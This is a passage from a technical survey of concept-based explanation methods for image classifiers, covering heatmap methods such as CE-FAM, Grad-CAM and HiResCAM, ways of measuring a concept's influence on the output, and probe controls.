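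The translator uses the tanh function, which makes the mapping nonlinear. Kuroki and Yamasaki chose tanh because it keeps negative values, which CLIP's embeddings contain. The translator has about 10.5 million weights, ten times as many as the affine mapping that Moayeri and colleagues fitted to ResNet-50. This makes it more able to predict a concept from other features, although the heatmap could reveal this. For example, if it predicted "red stripe" from the bill, the heatmap would show a bright spot on the bill. Because the mapping is nonlinear, the weights β now differ from one photograph to the next, and the heatmap no longer divides the score exactly, since a gradient describes only the effect of small changes.

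Training minimises the sum of two losses. Write h(z) for the translator's output, v for CLIP's embedding of the same image, and t for CLIP's embedding of a phrase:

L = MSE(h(z), v) + 0.001 × MSE(h(z) · t, v · t)

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term is the same objective used for the affine mapping. The second term compares concept scores, bringing the translator's score for each phrase close to CLIP's score for the same phrase and image. This term requires a list of concepts before training, and users who want to add concepts later can omit it with some loss of accuracy.

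Each concept has four candidate heatmaps, one per stage. To choose among them, Kuroki and Yamasaki measure how much the concept score depends on each stage. They rank the stage's channels by β_k z_k, the channel's weight times its average activation. In that order, they replace the channels' averages one after another with the mean over all channels of the stage, for example for the top 20 channels, and plot how far the concept score falls. The area under this curve is the association score, and the heatmap from the stage with the highest score is used as the concept region. The same procedure with the class probability in place of the concept score gives CE-FAM's estimate of a concept's contribution. In the examples they show, "hair" and "green", the best stage gave a well-defined region and the runner-up gave nothing meaningful.

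### Covering patches and querying words

Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps*, located concepts without gradients by covering parts of the image and measuring how the concept score changed. Their score came from a linear probe trained on labelled examples, but the procedure would work equally well with a score from a mapping. A black square of 30 by 30 pixels moves across the image in steps of 10 pixels, and the map gets a high value wherever covering the image lowers the score. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes about 400 passes through the network, while Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward one.

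Lucieri and colleagues compared occlusion with two gradient-based variants. Both keep only the 10% of the layer's numbers with the largest probe weights, then compute the gradient of those numbers with respect to the pixels for 15 copies of the image with random noise added. One variant averages the squared gradients, and the other takes the variance of the gradients. The test images were synthetic, with large geometric shapes on a black background and smaller shapes inside them, such as stars and ellipses, as the concepts. The location of every small shape was marked, so the researchers could measure how much of it each map found. Averaged over ten concepts, occlusion found 68% of the marked area, and the gradient variants found 38% and 36%.

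The same maps did less well on intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area shared by a map and the true region by the total area they cover. The best result was 26%. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, since the true regions were circles drawn around the shapes and each map kept only its brightest 2% of pixels. The comparison is also weak evidence about CE-FAM, because pixel-level gradients give sparse, scattered dots, whereas Grad-CAM stops at the activation maps and gives smooth patches. For class scores, Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254. That was better than the older methods they tried, but low enough that the two methods often differ on which parts of an image matter.

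Occlusion maps were most useful when they showed that a probe was detecting something other than the concept it was named for. Lucieri and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of celebrities as male or female, with 98.6% accuracy, and then fitted probes for attributes such as lipstick and facial hair. The map for "lipstick" highlighted the lips. But the map for "sideburns" highlighted beards in general, never sideburns specifically, and the maps for "goatee" and "mustache" were nearly the same. The probes for facial hair had all exceeded 80% accuracy, so the problem could not be detected from their scores alone. Lucieri and colleagues think the network had learned facial hair as a single feature because finer distinctions would not have helped it separate men from women. This seems plausible, although they had no ground-truth regions for these photographs and judged the maps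 by eye.

*DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) replaces the list of phrases with a language model. It trains a network to translate a classifier's activations into ten vectors, which prompt a frozen language model to describe what the activations encode. The training data were about three million captioned images from the web. To locate a word, the user feeds in the activations from one grid position at a time and records the probability that the language model assigns to the word. These probabilities, laid out over the grid, form the heatmap. The user can choose any word, even one that isn't among the classifier's labels.

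Dani and colleagues wanted descriptions of single positions, but a caption describes a whole image, so they had to train on activations averaged over all positions. This mismatch isn't a problem for an affine mapping, because mapping the average gives the same result as averaging the mapped positions. A large nonlinear network, however, may produce nonsense when an input is unlike those it was trained on. Dani and colleagues therefore left out random positions before averaging during training, and they also left out whole layers at random. In a test with CLIP's own image encoder, the caption quality score from the last layer alone was 4.7 without either measure, 73.7 when they left out layers, and 75.9 when they left out positions as well. All these captions described whole images, so the test supports leaving out layers much better than it supports leaving out positions.

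The heatmaps depend on the network under study, not only on the language model's general knowledge. In a photograph containing the written word "pizza", the map for "pizza" highlighted the writing for networks trained by CLIP's method, which learn from images paired with text, but not for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The maps also differed between layers. In a photograph of a zebra, the last layer of a CLIP-trained ResNet-50 gave a clear map for "zebra" but not for "pattern", while an early layer did the opposite.

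Dani and colleagues also compared their maps with Grad-CAM's by deletion, which removes pixels starting with the brightest on the map and tracks the probability of the class. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so lower scores are better. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and DeViL 0.466. In the reverse test, which inserts pixels in the same order and where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.763 and DeViL 0.697. DeViL did better only for insertion at an early layer. Grad-CAM has an advantage in these tests because it uses the gradient of the class whose probability they track. Still, anyone who can write the concept as a differentiable score has little reason to give up gradients. DeViL is more attractive for exploring a network when the user doesn't yet know which words to try.

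### Comparing regions with hand-drawn masks

Kuroki and Yamasaki used three measures to test their regions on Broden, a collection of 63,305 images in which annotators had outlined concepts. The outlines, or masks, cover 584 kinds of object, 234 kinds of object part, 11 colours and 32 materials.

The energy-based pointing game (EPG) adds up the heatmap's values inside the mask and divides by the sum over the whole image. A heatmap can score high with one intense spot on a large object, so EPG doesn't show whether the map covers the concept.

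Normalized region accuracy, or NRA, does measure coverage. A heatmap has no sharp edge, so Kuroki and Yamasaki cut it off at many levels, keeping the brightest 1% of pixels, then 2%, and so on, and compute the IoU with the mask each time. The area under the resulting curve is the AUC. Even a perfect heatmap gets a low AUC if the concept is small: on average 0.089 for parts of objects, compared with 0.197 for colours. A random heatmap gets more than zero, particularly when the mask is large. NRA places the observed AUC between these two limits:

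NRA = (AUC − AUC_random) / (AUC_perfect − AUC_random)

NRA is 0 for a map no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The hit rate is the share of all cases in which NRA exceeds 0.5.

The two methods in the comparison, CLIP-Dissect and WWW, use CLIP to attach concept names to single channels, and the activation map of the matching channel then serves as the region. These are the hit rates for ResNet-50:

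| Method | Objects | Parts | Colours | Materials | Mean | Mean with top-ranked map only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE-FAM | 0.436 | 0.185 | 0.114 | 0.255 | 0.247 | 0.149 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.113 | 0.270 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.105 |
| WWW | 0.154 | 0.052 | 0.185 | 0.063 | 0.114 | 0.048 |

The first five columns make every method look better than it would be in practice. For each concept, the researchers took the four candidate maps with the highest association scores, compared them with the true mask and kept the best match. Someone with a new photograph has no mask and must rely on the map that the method ranks first. In the last column, which uses that map alone, CE-FAM still leads, but only about one region in seven counts as a hit.

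CE-FAM's lead does not extend to colours. It located them correctly in 11.4% of cases, compared with 27.0% for CLIP-Dissect, and with top-ranked maps the figures fell to 4.4% and 15.4%. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour, so a weighted sum over hundreds of channels mainly adds noise. On EPG, CE-FAM scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect for colours (0.169 and 0.156), so its maps did fall on the right areas to some extent but covered them badly. Moayeri and colleagues' affine mapping also gave poor concept scores for colours.

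The mean gives the 11 colours as much weight as the 584 objects, which lowers CE-FAM's score. The hit rate favours CE-FAM, because CLIP-Dissect and WWW leave some concepts without any channel. The hit rate counts those concepts as misses, while the averages for EPG and NRA skip them, so CE-FAM's lead is larger on the hit rate than on NRA (0.361, against 0.334 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.278 for WWW).

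Whole objects are much easier to locate. On ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with masks for the labelled objects, CE-FAM reached a hit rate of 0.744 with ResNet-50, against 0.674 for WWW and 0.662 for CLIP-Dissect. The concepts in this test were the classes the classifier had learned, so the result doesn't carry over to bills and throat patches. With a vision transformer, the methods that rely on single channels almost failed. Using top-ranked maps, CLIP-Dissect and WWW had hit rates of 0.013 and 0.017 on Broden, against 0.193 for CE-FAM. Apparently, single channels in transformers seldom correspond to a concept people would recognise, and combining many of them matters more.

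Kuroki and Yamasaki also tested variations of CE-FAM, which had a mean hit rate of 0.247. Using only the last layer reduced the rate to 0.234, a smaller loss than the argument for four stages might suggest. Training without the list of concepts reduced it to 0.209. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP, a newer vision-language model, raised it to 0.295, more than any other change did. A good part of the error therefore seems to come from the concept detector rather than from how CE-FAM traces the score.

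All these measures score how well a heatmap matches a person's outline, which is different from how faithful it is to the classifier. Suppose a classifier's activations encode "wheel" only because a road is visible. A faithful heatmap would mark the road and score close to zero, while a less faithful one that marked the wheels would score well. The "sideburns" map was informative because it missed the sideburns. A low hit rate can therefore come from heatmaps that show the wrong source for the score or from classifiers that derive a concept from an unexpected part of the image, and Broden's masks don't distinguish the two.

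### What the grid and the averaging leave out

A heatmap is as coarse as the activation maps behind it. In the last layer of ResNet-50, each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, and the heatmap's smooth contours come from interpolation between cells. Selvaraju and colleagues used finer maps of 14 by 14 cells and still found that Grad-CAM missed bicycles, whose frames are very thin. Earlier layers have finer grids but do not yet encode whole objects, and the class heatmaps got worse the earlier the layer. Earlier layers may still be worth using for colours, since the best map for a colour in the Broden tests often came from one of CE-FAM's earlier stages.

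A cell also depends on more of the image than the square it covers. Every convolution combines neighbouring positions, so after many layers an activation can depend on pixels far away. The area that can influence it is its receptive field. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG16, an older convolutional classifier whose final layers have a separate weight for every position. They permanently set to zero all weights on the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last activation maps. The five remaining rows cover the top 80 of the image's 224 pixel rows, but only the bottom 54 pixel rows lost all influence on the output, because the fifth row of cells could still depend on pixels up to 90 rows below the area it covers on a heatmap.

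Dani and colleagues found a similar pattern with DeViL. They generated descriptions for the central position at several layers of a CLIP-trained ResNet-50 and compared each description with central crops of different sizes. Descriptions from an early layer best fitted crops of 64 by 64 pixels, while those from the last layer best fitted the full image. They measured the fit with the same network they were studying, so this is not independent confirmation, but it is what the architecture would lead one to expect. A cell over a woodpecker's crown may therefore respond to "red stripe" partly because of evidence on the bird's neck.

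Taimeskhanov and colleagues built their network to test Grad-CAM's use of a single weight for each channel. They made 100 images, each combining two photographs of the same kind of animal, one in the upper part and the other in the strip of 54 rows that couldn't affect the output. Grad-CAM marked both animals. The strip accounted for 22.7% of the heatmap's total strength, measured as the root of the summed squares, and for 21.6% in a second set of computer-generated pictures of stacked animals. Each channel's weight came from the upper animal, but Grad-CAM multiplied the channel's whole activation map by that weight, which highlighted the lower animal too.

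Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had earlier identified this fault and proposed a remedy. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies every activation by its own gradient and skips the averaging:

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k ∂y/∂A_k ⊙ A_k)

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the test by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, HiResCAM highlighted nothing in the unused strip, but it left 61% of the image blank when the network had ignored only 24%. This happens because each cell gathers information from other parts of the image, and the heatmap assigns all of it to the cell's own location.

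For most mappings onto CLIP, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. Draelos and Carin prove that this happens whenever a network averages its activation maps and then applies one linear layer. All gradients within a channel are then equal, as in the two-channel example, so averaging them changes nothing. The same holds for CE-FAM at the last convolutional layer, despite its nonlinear translator, because the concept score depends on each activation map only through its average. At earlier stages, the gradients can vary by position if backpropagation also follows the path through the later layers. They can also vary in any mapping that takes the activations before averaging. HiResCAM would be the safer choice in both cases.

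Averaging also removes information about location. In the two-channel example, moving the 4 in channel 1 from the top left to the bottom left leaves the channel's average at 1 and the concept score at 1.0, but the bright spot on the heatmap moves down with the activation. The spot's position comes from the classifier's activations, not from the mapping. The mapping was trained to predict one CLIP vector for the whole picture from channel averages, so its training did not depend on where a pattern lay. It can distinguish a red stripe on the head from one on the wing only if the classifier uses different channels for them.

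If the 4 is put back at the top left, where the bird's head is, and a second 4 is added to channel 1 at the bottom left, where there is a red berry, the channel's average rises to 2 and the score for "red stripe" to 1.9. The heatmap shows 0.9 on both the head and the berry. Both entries are correct, because the two places raised the score equally. Covering patches wouldn't distinguish them, since hiding either one lowers the score by 0.9.

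## Measuring whether a located concept affects the output

A bright spot on the woodpecker's head means the classifier's activations encode the concept "red stripe" at that position, but the stripe may still have no effect on the species the classifier predicts.

In the network with two channels, each channel averages 1, and the score for "red stripe" is 0.9 times the first average plus 0.1 times the second. Suppose the classifier's final layer reverses these weights, so that the score for "Northern Flicker" is 0.1 times the first average plus 0.9 times the second. Both scores are 1.0. Setting the first channel to zero cuts the concept score by 90% but the class score by only 10%, so the stripe has little effect on the class score even though the heatmap located it correctly.

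Zero is only one possible replacement, and others give different results:

| New average of the first channel | Concept score | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4, its typical value in photographs without a red stripe | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| 1, the mean of the two channels | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Someone who used the mean of the two channels would conclude that the first channel affects neither score. A concept's contribution is always measured against an alternative set of activations, so the number means little unless the reader knows which alternative was used.

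### Masking curves

A real layer has hundreds of channels, and a concept usually depends on many of them. To measure a concept's contribution, Kuroki and Yamasaki reuse the masking procedure that selects CE-FAM's heatmaps, but track the class probability instead of the concept score. If p is the original probability and p_n the probability after n replacements, the area under the curve for the first K channels is, up to scale,

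contribution = (1/K) Σ (p − p_n), for n = 1 to K

The area is large if the probability falls early and stays low. It is negative if the probability rises, as with "yellow" in the photograph of the indigo bunting.

The choice of K matters when concepts share channels. Suppose that a second concept, "dotted belly", weights the two channels by 0.1 and 0.9, just as the class does. If channels are replaced with zero and the class score stands in for the probability, the curve for "red stripe" drops by 0.1 after one channel is replaced and by a total of 1.0 after both. Its contribution is therefore 0.1 for K = 1 and 0.55 for K = 2, compared with 0.9 and 0.95 for "dotted belly". The concepts look much more alike with K = 2 because both curves end with the same channels replaced. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest a K of about 20. If two related concepts have many of their top 20 channels in common, as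 they may well do, each gets credit for the other's effect.

CE-FAM replaces the activations of important channels with the mean over all channels of the layer, which has the weakness shown in the last row of the table. Important channels usually lie above this mean, so the replacement lowers them. But a channel with a large weight and a small activation can lie below it, and masking that channel strengthens the concept it should remove. The mean also doesn't match the activations that a photograph without the concept would produce, since typical activations can differ a lot between channels of the same layer.

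CE-FAM can measure contributions at any of its four stages, which helps with colours and other simple features. Most earlier methods use only the layer before the final one. At CE-FAM's earlier stages, though, the channel averages feed only the side branch, so an edit must change the activation maps to affect the class probability. The later layers then receive a mix of replaced and untouched channels that perhaps no photograph would produce. The probability may fall because of this mix and not because the concept is missing.

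Changes in probability also understate a concept's effect when the classifier is very confident. If the scores of two classes differ by 10, the leading class has a probability of 0.99995. Removing a concept that supplied half of that difference would reduce it to 5 but lower the probability only to 0.993, so the concept would appear to contribute almost nothing.

Kuroki and Yamasaki support the measure with examples. For a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, masking the channels for "fish" greatly reduced the class probability. For a jay, "blue feather" had the largest contribution. They acknowledge that the measure is hard to validate because nobody knows the true contributions. A useful check would be to mask 20 random channels with similar activations and see whether the probability falls less, but their examples don't include this comparison. Without it, a large area shows only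 that these channels matter to the class, not that the concept does.

### Splitting a class score into concepts and patches

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that detecting a concept and measuring its influence require two different directions in the space of activations. The dot product of the decoding direction with the activations at one position is high where the concept is present. The encoding direction is the direction in which the activations change when more of the concept is present. In the mapping method, the weights Wt for a phrase are a decoding direction.

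The two can differ, as the toy network shows. The weights for reading "red stripe" are 0.9 and 0.1, but a red stripe in the photograph might raise the first channel's average by 1 and the second's by 0.5. The class score then rises by 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Editing only the first channel would have shown an effect of 0.1 and missed most of the stripe's influence, which runs through the second channel, shared with other concepts.

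If z is the reading of a concept at each position and x the activations there, the encoding direction can be estimated as

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

Doumanoglou and colleagues calculate this only over positions where the concept is present. A patch that shows a car doesn't show a tree, and including the other positions would mix this mutual exclusion into the estimate. On synthetic data with known directions, the restricted estimate matched them perfectly, while the unrestricted one was less reliable. A user of the mapping could apply the same formula to the readings for a CLIP phrase. The researchers found their directions by clustering the activations of unlabelled images and named them afterwards, so they didn't test that combination.

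With both directions, one can split a class score into contributions. For concept i at position p, the contribution to class c is

contribution = (u_c · s_i) × (v_p,i − b_p,i)

Here u_c holds the final layer's weights for the class, v_p,i is the amount of the concept at that position, and b_p,i is the amount in a baseline. The first factor is the same for every image and measures how much the class score changes with the concept. The second measures how much more or less of the concept this position has than the baseline. The products for all positions, laid out over the image, form a concept contribution map. The decomposition requires a network that ends by averaging over positions and applying one linear layer, as ResNets do. Because of the averaging, each position's share of the score is its product divided by the number of positions.

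The baseline is an artificial set of activations in which every concept detector sits exactly at its threshold, so no concept is clearly present or absent. While learning the directions, the researchers also penalise the classifier's confident predictions from these activations. The contributions therefore account for the difference between the image's class score and the score of an undecided classifier. This baseline is more meaningful than zero, although there may not be a photograph that produces it.

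Absent concepts can contribute too. If a concept counts against a class and the position has less of it than the baseline, both factors are negative, so the contribution is positive. Unlike a concept region, a contribution map can therefore be bright where the concept is missing.

In one example, a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes correctly labelled a photograph "baseball field" with a class score of 19.7, against a baseline of 0.0003. The largest positive contributions came from "batter's box", "baseball stadium", and the absence of "train" and "forest road". Only 0.28 of the score remained unexplained, which is unsurprising because the researchers used 512 directions for activations of 512 numbers, and 512 independent directions can reproduce any such activations exactly. Dividing the score among concepts also required a correction for imperfect training of the directions, and this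 correction reversed the sign of the contribution for eight concepts, including "sky" and "wall". Many of these contributions were small, but a user can't reliably tell whether the sky counted for or against "baseball field".

Explaining a class through concept directions goes back to interpretable basis decomposition (Zhou and colleagues, 2018), which learns a detector for each concept from labelled images. Doumanoglou and colleagues say their own maps go further by showing how much each concept adds or subtracts at each position, as well as where it lies. In a comparison on the same ResNet18, the older detectors found 60% of the patches that annotators had marked with a concept, while the newer unsupervised ones found 20%, with similar precision (84% and 81%). Contributions from the unsupervised directions may therefore belong to something narrower than the concept's name suggests.

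In the most convincing test of these directions, the researchers planted a flaw in a small network. They trained it to distinguish bishops, knights and rooks in pictures of chess pieces, and stamped the word "rook" on half of the rook images in the training set. The network reached 93% accuracy on clean pictures, but it classified every stamped picture as a rook, so accuracy on those fell to 34%. One of six learned detectors found the stamp. Wherever it fired, the researchers moved the activations back along the stamp's encoding direction until the detector's reading equalled the average for patches without a stamp. They set negative activations to zero, as the original layer would. Accuracy rose to 65% on stamped pictures and fell by only one percentage point on clean ones.

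They then repeated the edit with ten random directions. Nine left the accuracy on stamped pictures unchanged, and the tenth raised it by 15 points, half as much as the stamp's direction did. The masking curves lack this kind of comparison. Equally large edits in other directions rarely helped, so the improvement depended on the stamp. Moving along the decoding direction didn't improve accuracy either, which supports the claim that the direction used to read a concept can be the wrong one to edit. But a stamp that always looks the same is an unusually easy concept, and even here the edit recovered only about half of the lost accuracy.

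### Presence and influence in a deepfake detector

Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, applied the same method to a network that labels pictures of faces as real or fake. They extracted 16 concepts and named them after parts of the face. To measure each concept's influence, they pushed activations along its encoding direction and recorded how consistently the probability of a class rose or fell. The resulting sensitivity is 1 if the probability always rises, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if it does neither consistently.

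Four of the concepts show how much a concept's presence in the images can differ from its influence on the output. The middle columns give the share of test images in which the concept's detector fired. "DeepFakes" is one of the four manipulation methods in the test set.

| Concept | Real images | DeepFakes images | Sensitivity of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | 100% | −0.13 |
| Real mouth | 89.4% | 6.7% | 0.09 |
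| Real nose and mouth | 89.5% | 2.8% | 0.99 |
| Unnamed | 0% | 0% | 0.98 |

"Real mouth" appears in nearly the same proportions of real and manipulated images as "real nose and mouth". Based on concept scores alone, both would seem to be good explanations for the label "real", but only one of them consistently changes the output. The detector for the unnamed concept never fired, so the concept's high sensitivity shows how the network would respond to activations that the test images don't produce, which does little to explain why the network labels any actual face as real.

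Sensitivity also ignores the size of an effect. A concept that raises the probability by a thousandth in every image gets the same score as one that changes every label. Contribution maps show the size, and in a picture that the network correctly classified as fake, the maps for "fake eyes" and "fake mouth" were concentrated around the eyes and the mouth. Vanian and colleagues take this as confirmation that the network reacts to local traces of manipulation. However, they had named the concepts partly by where they appear, so some of the agreement follows from the naming. The names are also imprecise, since the area of "fake eyes" had an intersection over union of at most 0.03 with any single part of the face.

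To test the concepts as a set, the researchers took pairs of images and replaced the concept amounts in the first image's activations with those from the second, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. The network's output then matched its output for the second image 87% of the time. About 78% of the test images are fake, so two images drawn at random would have the same label about 66% of the time without any edit. If the researchers drew their pairs that way, the concepts account for much of the decision. The test does not measure the effect of any single one of the 16 concepts.

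In a further test, adding or removing selected concepts corrected 99.8% of misclassified images. The researchers chose the edits to reverse the label, using extreme values of each concept from the data. The result shows that the directions can steer the network, but not that a missing or superfluous concept caused the original mistake. Unlike the chess experiment, this test has no reported comparison with random directions. In a step-by-step version on 20 images, successive edits shifted the average class scores steadily towards the intended label.

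### Making a classifier perceive a concept

In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite test whether the output changes as expected when the network perceives a different concept. For example, a network that recognises freight trains should change its answer if it perceives a passenger car in place of a freight wagon. To test this, they overwrite the activations that signal the passenger car, which they call injecting the concept. They do this rather than alter the picture because the network might misidentify what an altered picture shows.

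Their method works with individual neurons, each of which gives one activation. For a concept such as "has a passenger car", they collect 200 images with it and 200 without, and draw the distribution of each neuron's activations in the two groups, f₁ and f₀. The neuron's sensitivity is one minus the overlap of the curves:

r = 1 − ∫ min(f₁(x), f₀(x)) dx

A neuron with r near 1 almost completely separates images with the concept from images without it. The researchers select the neurons with r above a threshold and compute each one's median activation for each group. To inject the concept into a new image, they set these neurons to the medians for "present" and run the rest of the network. To remove the concept, they use the medians for "absent" instead.

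The main experiment used XTRAINS, a collection of computer-drawn trains with logical rules that define each type. For example, a train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is type A. If a picture shows a passenger car but no reinforced car, injecting "has a reinforced car" should change the answer to type A. The rules also identify images for which an injection should make no difference. An edit that pushed every image towards type A would pass the first test but fail on these images.

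For four concepts that matter to type A, the researchers overwrote between 11 and 21 of the network's roughly two million neurons. The output was as expected in 91% to 100% of the images, depending on the concept and the kind of test. Results also depended on the replacement value. Averaged over the tests, the output was as expected in 98.0% of cases with medians, 97.3% with the most common activations, and only 89.7% with activations computed to satisfy a probe. Satisfying a probe evidently does not guarantee that later layers will respond as they would to the concept.

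Editing too few neurons leaves the output unchanged because other neurons still encode the original state, while editing too many worsens the results by including neurons that don't distinguish the concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite used a separate set of images to set the threshold for including neurons, choosing the value that most often gave the output the rules predict. This makes the method effective, but it also favours neurons that produce the expected output. Success therefore shows that the concept can control the output through some of the network's neurons, but it is weaker evidence that the network normally relies on them.

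For concepts that don't matter to type A, the researchers could not find such neurons. Even the 20 most sensitive neurons predicted three of the four irrelevant concepts with average accuracies of 60% to 67%, compared with 97% to 99% for the relevant ones. Average accuracy for the fourth, "mixed train", was 84%. A train with a passenger car, a freight wagon and an empty wagon counts as mixed, so neurons that respond to passenger cars may also help predict this concept.

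Shared neurons also complicate a test of how the network relates concepts. The researchers injected "empty train" into 1,000 images of trains with passenger cars, and in 95.6% of them a probe for "passenger car" switched from present to absent. Injecting "passenger car" into empty trains made the probe for "empty train" switch in only 2%. They conclude that the network had learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. This fits the somewhat weaker results for "passenger car" in the main experiment. But the probe could also switch because the injection overwrote neurons it reads, even if the network had learned no relation between the concepts. Checking how much the two sets of neurons overlap would help distinguish these explanations.

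Setting each neuron to its median keeps each activation within its normal range, but the combination may not occur in any image. For example, half of the neurons may normally be active for one design of passenger car and half for another. The edit would activate all of them, in an image whose other activations still correspond to a freight wagon. Synthetic trains vary little, which limits the problem, but photographs vary more. In a network trained on German traffic signs, the concept "black symbol" required 148 neurons, possibly because the symbols differ so much, and the output was as expected in 91% to 99% of the images.

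The researchers also used ImageNet photographs to compare the edit with a real change to the picture. When they covered the faces of Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, the classifier's accuracy on the breed fell from 70% to 36%. This drop is independent evidence that the classifier uses the face. They then injected the concept "Rhodesian ridgeback face" into 109 neurons with the faces still covered, and accuracy rose to 64%, recovering most of the loss.

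However, the face of a breed is nearly the same concept as the breed, so neurons that respond to it may simply be neurons for the class. Setting them to high values would then produce the label whatever the picture showed. The injection also corrected the classifier's label for 48% of 329 mislabelled ridgeback photographs. There is no reported figure for how many photographs of other dogs the same injection would relabel as ridgebacks, which is needed to tell whether it restores a missing concept or forces the label.

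## Separating the classifier's knowledge from the mapping's

The classifier supplies only the activations. The mapping's weights are learned from a large set of training images, and the meaning of the words comes from the concept detector. If the explanation for "Northern Flicker" is "red stripe", the phrase may reflect something the classifier encodes, what usually accompanies such birds in the training images, or what CLIP associates with woodpeckers, and the explanation reads the same in each case.

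In the extreme case, the activations preserve enough of the photograph to rebuild it, and the mapping is flexible enough to do so and then repeat CLIP's own computation. The concept scores would then match CLIP's perfectly for every classifier whose activations preserve the photograph, whether it identifies birds or tells day from night. They would describe the picture and explain nothing about the classifier. Training pushes towards this outcome because the basic objective is to bring the mapped embedding as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the picture, without reference to the classifier's output.

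Editing the activations and rerunning the classifier catches some of these errors. It tests whether certain activations affect the classifier's output, but checking whether "red stripe" is the right name for them requires other controls.

### Mappings that compute the concept themselves

The clearest measurements of how much a flexible mapping can learn by itself come from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that represents each word in the context of its sentence. As a control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same probes to predict these tags. Random tags have no connection with grammar, so a probe has to memorise which word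 has which tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random one. High accuracy on real tags with this layer is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the layer restored part of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

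The nonlinear probe also often mistagged words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, which the linear probe did much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe detected a plural ending and a name separately and combined them itself. A mapping that combined "red" and "head" into "red stripe on the head" would make the same kind of error.

For their other control, they kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced the layers that process context with untrained ones. A linear probe on these untrained layers reached 96.3% on parts of speech, against 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the probe reached 79.9% on the untrained layers, and 89.7% and 84.5% on the two trained layers. Despite the near tie on parts of speech, the second trained layer may still have learned something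 about them. Its selectivity was 31.4, against 20.6 for the untrained layers, so its probe relied less on memorised words.

Researchers disagree about whether random labels are a good way to test a probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control, which turns the control task into looking up words in a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model and found 74.48% accuracy on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random tags. A vector that identifies a word also determines the word's tag, however arbitrary the tag is.

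For a mapping onto CLIP, the untrained control would use a copy of ResNet-50 with random weights. One would fit a new mapping from the copy's activations to CLIP's embeddings of the same images, then compare the concept scores from the trained and untrained networks with human labels. An untrained network still preserves a lot of information about colour and texture, so some concepts would probably score well above chance. If "yellow" had an AUROC of 0.75 with the trained classifier and 0.74 with the untrained copy, the score would be little evidence of what the classifier had learned, though the classifier might still use the colour.

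Refitting the mapping after shuffling the CLIP embeddings among the images tests whether it can memorise them. An affine mapping is almost certain to pass, because with 2,048 inputs and 1.28 million images, a regression on shuffled targets explains on average only about 0.16% of the variation, even in its own training data. The more serious risk is that concept scores come from the class label rather than from what is visible in the image. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an affine mapping has enough weights to assign each class roughly its average CLIP embedding. If it did, "red stripe" would score high for every photograph classified as a Northern Flicker, even one with the head out of view, and the explanation would only restate the label. The mapping that Moayeri and colleagues fitted must do more than this, because it worked for classes absent from its training data, but part of any concept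 score may still come from the class. Comparing photographs of the same species with the stripe visible and hidden would show how much.

### Correlated concepts

Any property that usually accompanies a concept can stand in for it, as the class label can. Suppose a classifier encodes the length of a bird's bill but not whether the bird has a red stripe. In the mapping's training photographs, half the birds have long bills, and 90% of those have the stripe, compared with 10% of the short-billed birds. The most accurate mapping therefore predicts a stripe whenever the bill is long, which is correct for 90% of new photographs from the same source. This prediction is correct only half the time in a test set where all four combinations of bill length and stripe are equally common, and only such a test set shows that the classifier never encoded the stripe.

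*Probing the Probes* shows how well substitution can work with ordinary photographs. For each of 148 kinds of object in Broden, the researchers trained a linear probe on ResNet-50's activations, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected 50 other images without the object that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a new probe with those as its positive examples. The new probe for "horse" therefore had no labelled horse in its training data. The new probes averaged 74% accuracy on test images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for chance.

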